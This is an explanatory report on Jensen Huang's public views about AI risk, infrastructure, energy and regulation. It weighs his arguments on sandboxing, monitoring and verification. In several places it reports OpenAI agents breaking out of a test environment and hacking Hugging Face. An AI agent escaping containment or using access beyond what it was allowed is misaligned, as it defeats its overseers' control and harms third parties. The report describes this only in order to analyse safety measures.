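# Jensen Huang's public views on AI risk, jobs and regulation

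## Who Jensen Huang is and why his opinions on AI carry weight

Jensen Huang is the co-founder, president and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for chips used to train and run AI systems. He is also the most prominent person in the industry to reject warnings of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because a system acts against its makers' intentions. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) compares Huang's remarks from that summer and autumn with those of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Both companies buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia owns part of each.

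Huang was born in Taiwan and moved to the United States as a child. He studied electrical engineering at Oregon State University and Stanford, worked as a chip designer, and founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem. He has led the company since its founding.

He also has the attention of the American president. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) described him as one of the business leaders with most influence on Donald Trump over AI policy, and credited him with persuading the government to let chipmakers sell some chips to China. Trump once telephoned him in the middle of a presentation to say that AI "doomerism" was a hoax, as Hong recounted. ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who warns of catastrophic risk, and Huang uses it too.)

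### What Nvidia's chips do

Nvidia started out making graphics processing units, or GPUs, for video games. To draw one frame, a computer has to calculate the colour of millions of points on the screen, and these calculations seldom depend on each other. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that all do the same kind of calculation at once, while an ordinary processor has a few faster cores suited to long chains of different instructions.

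The arithmetic inside an AI model happens to have the same structure. A language model consists mostly of parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which are adjustable numbers arranged in large rectangular grids. Software turns a piece of text into a list of numbers *x* and multiplies that list by one grid after another, with some simpler steps in between. Each number that comes out is a sum of products, such as *y*₁ = *w*₁₁*x*₁ + *w*₁₂*x*₂ + …, where the *w*s are the parameters. The *y*s in a given step don't depend on one another, so the GPU's cores can compute them at the same time.

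Training sets the values of a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in some text, and the software measures the error, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce it, and shifts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, takes only the prediction step, but a provider has to repeat that step for every token of every answer to every user.

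By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand chips would need 17 days if none ever sat idle. In practice many sit idle because the chips must constantly exchange results, which is why Nvidia now sells networking equipment and complete racks as well as chips. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs to work on one model together.

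Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They rely on Nvidia partly out of long habit. Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs, in 2007, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. (Hinton has since become one of the best-known people to give the warnings about AI that Huang rejects.) Researchers went on to write most of their software for Nvidia hardware, and a lab that switches to another chip has to rewrite and retune a good deal of it.

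Huang puts the dependence more strongly. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said in November 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025); xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. He dated the relationship with OpenAI to 2016, when he delivered an early AI supercomputer to it. Only that day, Nvidia (2025) announced that Anthropic would run on its systems "for the first time", starting with one gigawatt of capacity, against at least ten gigawatts for OpenAI. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic had already reached the frontier largely on chips that Amazon and Google design, and Google trains its own models on its own chips, so a lab can manage without Nvidia, though few have tried.

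### How large the company is

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, very large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion. Frontier labs rent much of their computing from such clouds, so part of their demand reaches Nvidia indirectly.

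NVIDIA has few customers for a company of its size. In its filing for the previous quarter, NVIDIA (2026) disclosed that five direct customers accounted for 70 per cent of the money it was owed on 26 July. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for another company, so these five may not be the firms that use the chips.

Nvidia's market value was almost $4 trillion on 24 November 2026, more than $1 trillion below Apple's, according to Mawson (2026) in *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*. In October 2025 it had been the first company to pass $5 trillion. Investors clearly attribute some of Nvidia's value to Huang himself, since the shares rose 31 per cent on news of his return. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, valued that gain at about $1 trillion. By Mawson's prices, however, the gain mostly reversed the fall during his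 absence, as the shares peaked that day at $171.50, not far above their close of $166.19 on the day he resigned.

### What Nvidia stands to gain or lose

If frontier labs slowed down, or governments made them, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. It has also made large commitments to its suppliers on the assumption that this will not happen. Tom's Hardware reported that its commitments for components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters before. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements in certain cases.

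Nvidia also invests in the AI industry. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Its holdings in other companies then stood at $109.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), and $65.5 billion of this was in private companies. UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the younger labs Thinking Machines and Reflection among these private companies.

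Nvidia has spent the $58.1 billion, but how much went to each lab is unconfirmed. The best-known figures are the most Nvidia might invest. A letter of intent from September 2025 set out up to $100 billion for OpenAI, and an agreement that November set out up to $10 billion for Anthropic. Nvidia listed the Anthropic investment among its highlights for the quarter that ended in January 2026, but the note on private holdings in its July 2026 accounts gives only a single total, without separate figures for the two labs.

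These stakes already matter to Nvidia's profits. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, Nvidia recorded gains of $23.7 billion on shares in other companies, about a sixth of its profit before tax. These gains are erratic, with only $1.8 billion recorded in the following quarter. Nvidia had also committed to invest a further $25 billion, subject to conditions, in AI model makers, companies that finance data centres, and other private firms.

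Nvidia has also given guarantees, under which it has to pay if somebody else cannot. They came to $118 billion in October 2026, of which $105 billion supports a single data-centre project in Ohio that UA.News identified as OpenAI's. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would cut both its chip sales and the value of its investments. He added that someone "really cynical" might suspect Nvidia of financing some of the demand for its own products.

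Government policy also directly affects Nvidia's revenue. Asianet Newsable reported that Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Any loosening of export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to named countries, would therefore add to that forecast.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons not to play down the dangers of AI. Hong observed that more spending on security against rogue AI agents would also sell chips, and Nvidia has its own product in that market. Huang also offends paying customers when he attacks the lab leaders. In its account of an interview with him in July 2026, Axios noted that he criticised unnamed companies while supplying both OpenAI and Anthropic. His financial stake is a good reason to check his arguments closely, but not to dismiss them without checking.

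### Open-weight models and Hugging Face

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the best-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Customers send requests to servers the company controls, and the company can refuse a request, look for misuse or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a skilled user can train away its refusals. But outside researchers can inspect it, and a small firm or a government can build on it without a frontier lab's permission.

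Nvidia has a commercial interest in this arrangement, since every organisation that runs its own copy needs chips. It also makes open models, including the Nemotron family. In July 2026 Nvidia had $29 billion in cloud computing commitments to support research on these models and on software for self-driving vehicles.

Nvidia's largest move in this field is its agreed purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The Next Web reported on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to keep the site open. The purchase had not closed at the last report. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Later in September, Nvidia released safety software for AI agents, and Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano claimed that the software could have stopped the breach if frontier labs had used it early on, as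 Hong reported.

### His public statements, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024 Huang mostly talked about what AI would make possible and how soon. In mid-2025 he began to answer Amodei by name, and by the summer of 2026 he was attacking warnings about AI and questioning the motives behind them. Some of his statements came in live interviews, where he tends to speak in absolutes, and others in company announcements, where the wording is more careful. On the day of his reinstatement, NPR reported plans for him to testify before Congress.

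| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2023 | Graduation speech, National Taiwan University, Taipei | AI and the careers of new graduates |
| 29 November 2023 | New York Times DealBook Summit, New York | How soon AI might match human abilities |
| 12 February 2024 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | National AI infrastructure; whether children still need to learn programming |
| 11 June 2025 | VivaTech conference, Paris | Amodei's forecast of job losses; who should develop AI |
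| 19 November 2025 | Nvidia's quarterly results, as reported by Fortune | Nvidia as supplier to the frontier labs and investor in them |
| January 2026 | *No Priors* podcast | "Doomer" warnings and their effect on AI investment |
| 21 January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI as an infrastructure industry in five layers |
| July 2026 | Interview with Axios, Fort Worth, Texas | Human extinction, job losses and the influence of "science fiction" on policy |
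| September 2026 | G20 Innovation Summit, in conversation with Howard Lutnick | Which harms governments should regulate |
| About 20 September 2026 | Interview with CBS News | Predictions of the end of the world; the motives of other AI leaders; the pace of development |
| 28 September 2026 | Nvidia press release on its Open Agent Safety Platform | Safety research as a condition of AI's benefits |
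| 23 November 2026 | Statement on his reinstatement | Nvidia's role in a "new industrial revolution" |

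## Huang's picture of AI as industrial infrastructure

Huang describes AI as a heavy industry. He calls it a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. He used this description in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which published the conversation as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He repeated it at Davos in January 2026, wrote it up in March, and explained it again in September in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. Much of what he wants governments to do about AI follows from this view of the industry.

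### The five layers

In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), a March essay on Nvidia's website, Huang describes energy as the bottom layer and calls it "the binding constraint" on how much intelligence the whole system can produce.

Chips, Nvidia's main layer, turn the electricity into computation. Huang says they need to do a great many calculations in parallel, with fast memory and fast links to one another. He says progress in chips determines how quickly AI can grow and how cheap it becomes.

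Huang's description of the infrastructure layer has changed. In December he described it mainly as software that runs on the chips, such as CUDA, and then added land, power, buildings and finance. By March he was describing it as land, power delivery, cooling, construction, networking and the systems that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine.

Models come fourth, and Huang tends to play down the famous ones. He told CSIS that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were four of about 1.5 million models in the world, and that others work with proteins, chemicals, the laws of physics or the movements of robots. This count gives a small specialised model the same weight as ChatGPT. But Huang put the frontier labs' share of computing demand at 25 to 30 per cent on the investment podcast BG2 in October 2026. Huxiu's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026), an account of that conversation on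 a Chinese business site, adds that he counted five or six such labs among Nvidia's customers.

Applications are the top layer and include legal services, drug discovery, factory robots and self-driving cars. Huang said at Davos that this layer "ultimately, is where economic benefit will happen", according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. He told Klein that he cared about this layer most, according to 冷眸's (2026) Chinese write-up of the interview, *黄仁勋最新访谈*.

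So far, though, much of the profit has gone to the chip layer, judging by Nvidia's $65.3 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia is also trying to earn more from the other layers. Huxiu reported that Nvidia charges businesses several thousand dollars a year per GPU for software, and that about half of the roughly 20 million GPUs it ships each year go to businesses. If all of those businesses paid, each year's shipments would bring in tens of billions of dollars a year in licence fees. Nvidia is also exploring deals that would give it a share of cloud companies' revenue. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to have your cake and eat it* suggested that Nvidia could extend its control from chips to energy, models and applications. Its agreed purchase of Hugging Face and its stakes in the labs already extend its business into layers above chips.

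At CSIS, Huang went through the layers to compare the United States with China:

| Layer | Huang's comparison, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much, and its supply is growing fast while America's is roughly flat |
| Chips | The United States is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | A large American data centre takes about three years to build, and China builds far faster |
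| Models | American frontier models lead by about six months, but China is well ahead on open-source models |
| Applications | About 80 per cent of Chinese people would expect AI to do more good than harm, and in America it would be the other way round |

The last row is Huang's guess at what a poll would find, and he cited no survey. Huang thinks the United States leads in chips and frontier models but trails in areas that depend on power stations, building permits and public opinion.

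### AI factories, and computing that generates its answers

Huang calls a data centre built to produce AI output an "AI factory". The name fits his claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, quoted by Ojha in *Jensen Huang Would Like You to Think Bigger*, that computing is moving from a "retrieval-based system" to a "generative-based system". In a retrieval-based system, a server finds a stored web page or film and sends a copy, and each additional copy costs almost nothing. A language model computes each answer afresh, so the provider's costs rise with every question.

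By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. That would occupy the chip in the earlier example for half a second, and a system that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers may use many times as many operations. This is why Huang compares AI to a factory, which needs power and machinery for every unit it makes. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, published as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age* (2026), he likened the AI factory, which turns electricity into tokens, to Siemens' dynamo, which turned motion into electricity.

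Huang's history is a little oversimplified. He writes that software was "prerecorded" for most of computing history, but Nvidia's own first business was drawing video-game frames that nobody had stored in advance. Retrieval is also still used, since many AI products look up documents before they write an answer. Huang estimated on BG2 that about a third of the computing demand Nvidia serves comes from data processing, scientific simulation, graphics and older kinds of machine learning. He said this third would exist without any AI lab and was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year.

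Tokens also differ from electricity, which is the same whichever power station produces it. A thousand tokens may be a correct diagnosis, a wrong one, or a set of commands that another computer will carry out, depending largely on which model produces them.

### What a gigawatt costs and earns

In March 2026, Huang said a one-gigawatt AI factory costs "probably $50, $60 billion" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. He has also said that a gigawatt rents for $40 to $50 billion a year. At those figures, rental revenue would equal the building cost in 12 to 18 months.

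These are a seller's estimates, and they cover only the purchase price and the rent, though adding electricity would change little. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed price of 8 cents would cost about $700 million, or less than 2 per cent of the rent. At these rents a data-centre owner can pay almost any price for electricity but can't operate without it, which makes sense of Huang's emphasis on energy.

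Interest, staff, repairs and idle chips all matter more. So does construction time, because Huang says an American data centre takes three years to build, and the owner pays for capital during those years but collects no rent. The ageing of the chips may matter most. Huang told CSIS that Nvidia's technology does perhaps five or ten times as much each year for about the same power, so an owner of last year's chips competes with somebody who gets several times the output from the same electricity. If the rent starts at $45 billion and halves each year, it brings in about $79 billion over three years, compared with $135 billion if it had stayed steady. The rent could hold up if computing stays very scarce, as Huang expects, but his figures don't prove that it will.

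Someone must also be able to pay that rent. Brad Gerstner, the investor who hosts BG2, estimated that frontier labs and some related model companies would have revenue of about $200 billion in 2026, and that this would have to reach $400 billion in 2027 to justify the industry's spending. Figures from the same conversation put the capacity of sites available for new data centres in 2027 at 35 to 40 gigawatts. If frontier labs took 25 to 30 per cent of that capacity at Huang's rent, they would owe between $350 billion and $600 billion a year for it, on top of what they already pay. They would have to pay much less than Huang's figure, have outside investors cover the difference, or increase revenue even faster than Gerstner supposed.

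Huang replied to Gerstner that people worry too much about two labs, because thousands of start-ups and newer cloud companies make up another third of demand. His point about who else buys chips is fair, but it doesn't settle whether those buyers can afford the computing capacity they rent.

Nvidia has also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise over $500 billion from outside investors over time to finance AI infrastructure. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, interviewed Huang at Davos and said there that AI infrastructure would be a great investment for pension funds.

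### Adoption as the measure of success

Huang thinks governments should focus on how many of their industries use AI rather than on whose model is best. "Whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution," he told CSIS. His example was electricity, which he said Britain invented and the United States applied faster and more broadly. On this view, a country with the best model could still lose if its hospitals and factories were slow to adopt AI. Public fear that slows adoption is therefore an economic problem too, and he asked his audience not to describe AI in "science fiction movie ways".

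The comparison also supports his case for spreading AI widely. At Davos he said every country should treat AI like electricity or roads and develop its own, drawing on its language and culture. He told Klein that companies and countries want control over software once it becomes infrastructure, so they need open-weight models, which they can adapt to their own data. According to 冷眸, he claimed that open models had grown from about 20 per cent of token use at the start of 2026 to about 70 per cent by September. Such a shift would also increase Nvidia's chip sales.

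Power and building sites then become the urgent problems. Huxiu reported that announced chip demand for 2027 came to about 50 gigawatts, so sites for 35 to 40 gigawatts would leave 20 to 30 percent of that demand unmet. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave a slightly higher estimate of 43 gigawatts of new capacity. Such a shortage limits how much anyone can build, but it may raise Nvidia's market share, presumably because customers with a fixed supply of electricity want the chips that do the most computing per watt.

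Huang wants the United States to use every form of energy it can. At CSIS he said that data centres can't rely on the grid and should build "behind the meter", which means generating power on their own sites. He also wanted the country to speed up nuclear power. In his essay he complains of a shortage of electricians, plumbers, pipefitters and steelworkers. John Hamre, his host at CSIS, went further and proposed some form of federal preemption, a national rule that displaces state or local ones, to overcome local objections. Hamre stressed that this was his own view, and Huang thanked him for saying so.

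Some of Huang's energy figures are only rhetoric. He told CSIS that chip performance improves tenfold each year while demand rises by "a factor of 10,000, a million times each year". At the lower rate, the industry would need about a thousand times as much power each year as the year before. His claim on BG2 is easier to believe. He said that over ten years the cost of a given amount of machine intelligence falls by a factor of 100,000 while use rises about a millionfold, so total spending would grow tenfold.

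### Fossil fuel and the neighbours

Huang acknowledges that the building boom will raise emissions at first. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes him telling Klein that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time. He added that the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". In 冷眸's summary of the argument, AI raises fossil-fuel use in the short run and speeds up investment in sustainable energy in the long run.

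Jacobin, a socialist magazine, objected that Huang was vague about how this would happen, since he listed solar, nuclear, hydro and fusion without saying which would achieve it. It concluded that AI could help the climate only under public control. The objection holds even if that conclusion is wrong. Money spent on electricity goes to whatever generation a developer can get fastest, which in Texas has often meant gas. Something else, such as a carbon price or much cheaper nuclear power, would have to direct the money to clean sources.

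Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centres. Huang told Klein that alarmism about AI was damaging local support for them, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). The day before, Nvidia's head of sustainability had similarly blamed "fear of the unknown", according to *‘Fear of the unknown’ drives data center pushback, Nvidia exec says* (Capelouto, 2026).

Most of the complaints on record are more practical. Residents in Texas objected to gas plants, strained water supplies, pollution and rising electricity bills, according to Mother Jones' *The single most toxic issue in the midterms* (2026). Greg Abbott, the state's Republican governor, had promoted Texas as a place to build almost anything, but while running for re-election he announced steps that amounted to a moratorium. In Maryland, a resident collected more than 25,000 signatures against a $5 billion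 data-centre campus on the site of an abandoned shopping mall, and the county council approved a two-year moratorium on new applications.

Meyrat (2026), in *The AI industry’s biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots*, also covers the Maryland story, but as a columnist who would rather see the site developed. He cites an Associated Press finding that about three-quarters of voters in the 2026 midterms opposed a new data centre in their community, and he thinks the industry makes matters worse when it tells them they misunderstand their own interests. The poll figure alone doesn't show how much of the opposition comes from fear of AI itself, but a family worried about its electricity bill would still be worried if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

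### How far the comparison with electricity holds

Electricity became a closely regulated industry in the United States. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most other states soon did the same. These commissions set prices, require companies to serve everyone in their area, and often review plans for new power stations. The federal government also regulates aviation closely. It has certified aircraft designs since the 1920s, and new airliners need its approval before they enter passenger service. Governments have regulated the internet much less. Huang often mentions electricity and the internet together, so his comparison supports either heavy regulation or very little.

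Data centres have sometimes escaped even the existing rules for electricity. In many states a utility files a long-term plan for meeting demand, which consumer groups and the regulator's staff can challenge. In the essay *NN#3*, the energy writer Nelder (2026) argues that data centres now win approval outside these proceedings on vague claims of emergency. Data centres that generate their own power behind the meter could take still more of the decision away from utility planners, although they might also spare other customers the cost of new power lines. If AI is essential infrastructure, a regulator might also reasonably ask about the market power of Nvidia, which supplies most of its chips, though Huang doesn't draw that conclusion.

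The best-known defence of the comparison, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more cautious than Huang's. They argue that AI will change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Huang that people can keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means, and they oppose policies designed around the arrival of superintelligence. But their timetable is awkward for him, because if adoption takes decades, much of the demand may arrive long after today's chips are obsolete.

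Huang's comparison of AI to electricity doesn't settle what to do about AI systems that act on their own. Unlike a power station, an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps by sending commands to other programs, can look for another way to reach its target when an engineer shuts off the first. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of their test environment, as Dina recounted. Huang told Klein that an agent is ordinary software with an objective and that the breach was an engineering failure. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't support that claim, because it concerns how AI reaches its users, not how a model behaves. An electrical engineer can calculate beforehand what a cable will do under a given load, whereas labs have to find out much of what a new model will do by testing it, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

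## Huang's case against catastrophic-risk warnings

Huang gave most of his reasons for thinking that people can keep AI under control in interviews between January and October 2026. Put together from those interviews and stated as strongly as possible, his argument has five steps:

1. AI is software. People write the code, choose the objectives and own the machines it runs on, and it has no will of its own.
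2. When software misbehaves, engineers can find out why and fix it. For AI this means containment, which keeps a system under test isolated from outside networks and machines, and alignment, which makes it pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend.
3. Nobody has a scientific way to work out the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Figures such as 10 per cent are opinions, and governments shouldn't base policy on them.
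4. Fear does harm now. It discourages investment that would make AI safer, and it turns the public against using AI.
5. Labs should therefore put far more of their effort into safety engineering, and governments should concentrate on harms that have actually happened.

Huang accepts that AI carries risks. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he granted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the people he was criticising, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. But he thought too much of the messaging, 90 per cent by his estimate, was about doom. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS News in September that concerns about AI safety were legitimate. Huxiu describes him in the Klein interview as accepting that risks exist but objecting when people make them mysterious.

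### Software without a will

Huang told Klein that AI has objectives but no will, according to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report on the interview. If Huang is right, AI would not come to resent its makers, as machines do in some films. But an agent could still do damage through the way it pursues an ordinary objective that somebody gave it.

People also build AI less directly than they build other software. A programmer writes an accounting program line by line and can usually trace a fault to a particular line. Training sets a language model's parameters, so if the model does something wrong, there is usually no line to correct. Engineers instead train it further on better examples and test whether the behaviour has stopped, but it may stop only in situations that resemble the tests.

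Huang is also calm because he thinks the most powerful kind of AI is nowhere near. On *No Priors* he said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create "God AI", meaning one system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics all supremely well. He said it might come someday, on a "biblical" or "galactic" scale. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* adds that he disliked the idea of one gigantic system belonging to a company or a country. He said that if people wanted to take it to that level, "we should just stop everything".

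This is a very high bar. In November 2023 Huang told the DealBook Summit that AI might be fairly competitive with people on tests of intelligence within five years, so he doesn't think human-level ability in many fields is remote. And most of the warnings assume AI far less capable than God AI. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face only had to be good at hacking.

### Containment, and the comparison with web browsers

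Huang told Klein that the Hugging Face breach exposed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. For containment, he said, testers have to isolate agents properly. For alignment, they have to tell the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits, Dina reported.

Huang went further in London that October, saying that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). He compared AI agents to websites on the early consumer internet, when visiting the wrong page could infect a PC with a virus. Browser makers solved this by isolating each website from the rest of the computer, and he wants the same for agents.

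In a modern browser, code from a web page runs in a restricted process, often called a sandbox, which can't open the user's files or start other programs. If the page needs something outside the sandbox, such as the camera, it has to request access from a more trusted part of the browser, which can deny it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that displays the page therefore controls only the sandbox, and needs another bug to get out.

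Nvidia's safety platform applies this idea to agents, as Hong described. A program called OpenShell puts each agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, tools, networks and credentials. A second layer, Sentry, monitors the agent from outside. Sentry runs on data processing units, separate chips that handle a server's network traffic and storage. An agent that took over the main processor therefore wouldn't automatically control Sentry. Nvidia claims Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary.

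The browser comparison is good up to a point. Sandboxes made the web much safer, and labs can clearly do better than they did in July. But attackers still escape from browsers, and in most years Google has to fix several Chrome flaws that somebody is already exploiting. Agents are also harder to confine than web pages, because companies use them to read files, log in to accounts and send commands. The sandbox therefore needs openings, and a more capable agent will be better at finding ways to misuse them.

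Huang's account of alignment has a similar gap. A developer can forbid an agent from stealing passwords or attacking other companies' servers, but can't list every harmful method a capable system might use. The agent has to generalise from the examples it gets, and how reliably it does so is one of the main disagreements among researchers.

Huang nevertheless sets a strict standard for accidents. "I'm willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity," he said in London. Altman had told Vanity Fair earlier that month that the world might have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks and scams, in return for AI's benefits. Huang is less tolerant of risk here than the head of a frontier lab whose warnings he calls irresponsible. He seems to mean this as a target rather than a condition for releasing a product, which would stop the release of almost any software, because he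 added that everyone should do all they can to avoid incidents.

### Nvidia's 80/20 rule

Huang's most specific proposal comes from chip design. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design. He said most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He expects this balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

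Chip companies spend so much time on verification because mistakes are expensive. Engineers first describe the circuit in code, simulate it, and compare its output with the specification. Once a factory has made the chip, engineers often can't fix an error with a software update, and a corrected version may take months. In 1994 Intel found that its Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, and replacing the chips cost it $475 million.

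Testing every case is usually impossible. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 10²² years. Engineers instead prove mathematically that the circuit always gives the right product, which they can do because everyone agrees what multiplication is.

A language model has far more possible inputs. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. An even greater difficulty is that no formula defines the right response to each prompt, so engineers have no complete specification against which to prove the model correct. More evaluation is valuable because it will find more faults, but it can't show that none are left. Even if AI labs spent the same share of their effort on verification as Nvidia does, it would therefore give them less confidence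 in their models than it gives Nvidia in its chips.

The 80 per cent figure for the labs is Huang's estimate, but some evidence supports his complaint. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for that work.

The effect of a flip depends on whether the lab's budget grows. Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort and devotes 80 to capability and 20 to safety. If the total stays fixed, the flip cuts capability work to 20 units, a quarter of what it was. That would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safeguards can keep up, and it would probably slow those gains considerably. If the lab instead keeps capability at 80 units, it needs 320 units of safety work to reach the same ratio. That is sixteen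 times as much safety work as before, and it raises the total to 400 units, four times the original budget.

Huang's tenfold figure fits the second case better. Multiplying 20 units of safety work by ten gives 200, or about 71 per cent of the total if capability work stays at 80. The lab would then need 280 units of computing instead of 100, and Nvidia would presumably sell it many of the chips. These figures equate effort with computing power, which is inaccurate because people do much of the safety work. Huang and those who want to slow down could therefore agree that labs should do much more safety work but disagree about whether capability work should shrink to make room for it.

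Huang seems to see little conflict between speed and safety. According to 董, he told Klein that unsafe technology isn't advanced, and that alignment and evaluation are part of technical progress. This is true of products that customers can reject. But Huxiu also reports that he urged labs to move resources from capability to verification, and if they have to do that, safety does slow them somewhat.

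He also supported outside safety auditors, one of the proposals in a letter that more than 1,300 lab employees had signed. In doing so, he effectively conceded that a lab's own verification may not be enough.

### Aircraft and backup systems

On Cleo Abram's *Huge if True* podcast in early 2025, Huang used another engineering comparison, likening AI safety to the layers of protection around an airliner. The aircraft has several flight computers in case one fails, two pilots can take over from them, and air traffic controllers watch from the ground. He wanted similar layers around AI systems.

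Redundancy of this kind can be very effective. If each of three computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in 10¹² hours. But if just 1 per cent of those failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a bug in shared software, all three will fail together about once in a million hours, which is a million times as often. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in 1996, when its main and backup guidance computers, which ran the same software, both shut down because of the same error.

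A second copy of an AI model is a poor check on the first because it may have the same blind spots. A monitor on separate hardware, or a person who can switch the system off, gives more protection.

Huang returned to aviation in his CBS interview. According to Whiteside in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, his point was that airlines must take safety very seriously, so passengers needn't worry. Huang attributed the recent AI incidents to companies moving from laboratory experiments to products, where safety matters more. This doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack very well, because that attack began in a laboratory test.

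Airliners also became safe partly through crashes. Investigators found the causes, and manufacturers and regulators changed designs and procedures. Huang made a related argument at a G20 event in September, when he said that AI could become safer as it advanced, as cars had. Society can learn from accidents that most people survive. People who warn of catastrophic risk worry about a failure so large that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and the history of cars and aircraft provides little evidence of how likely that is.

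### Whether anyone can put a number on extinction

In a CBS excerpt released on 18 September 2026, Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0 per cent. He called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Five days later, Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys society. Huang said the estimate had no grounding in science or research and that Hinton was irresponsible to give it. He pointed to Hinton's old forecast about radiologists, which he said had failed.

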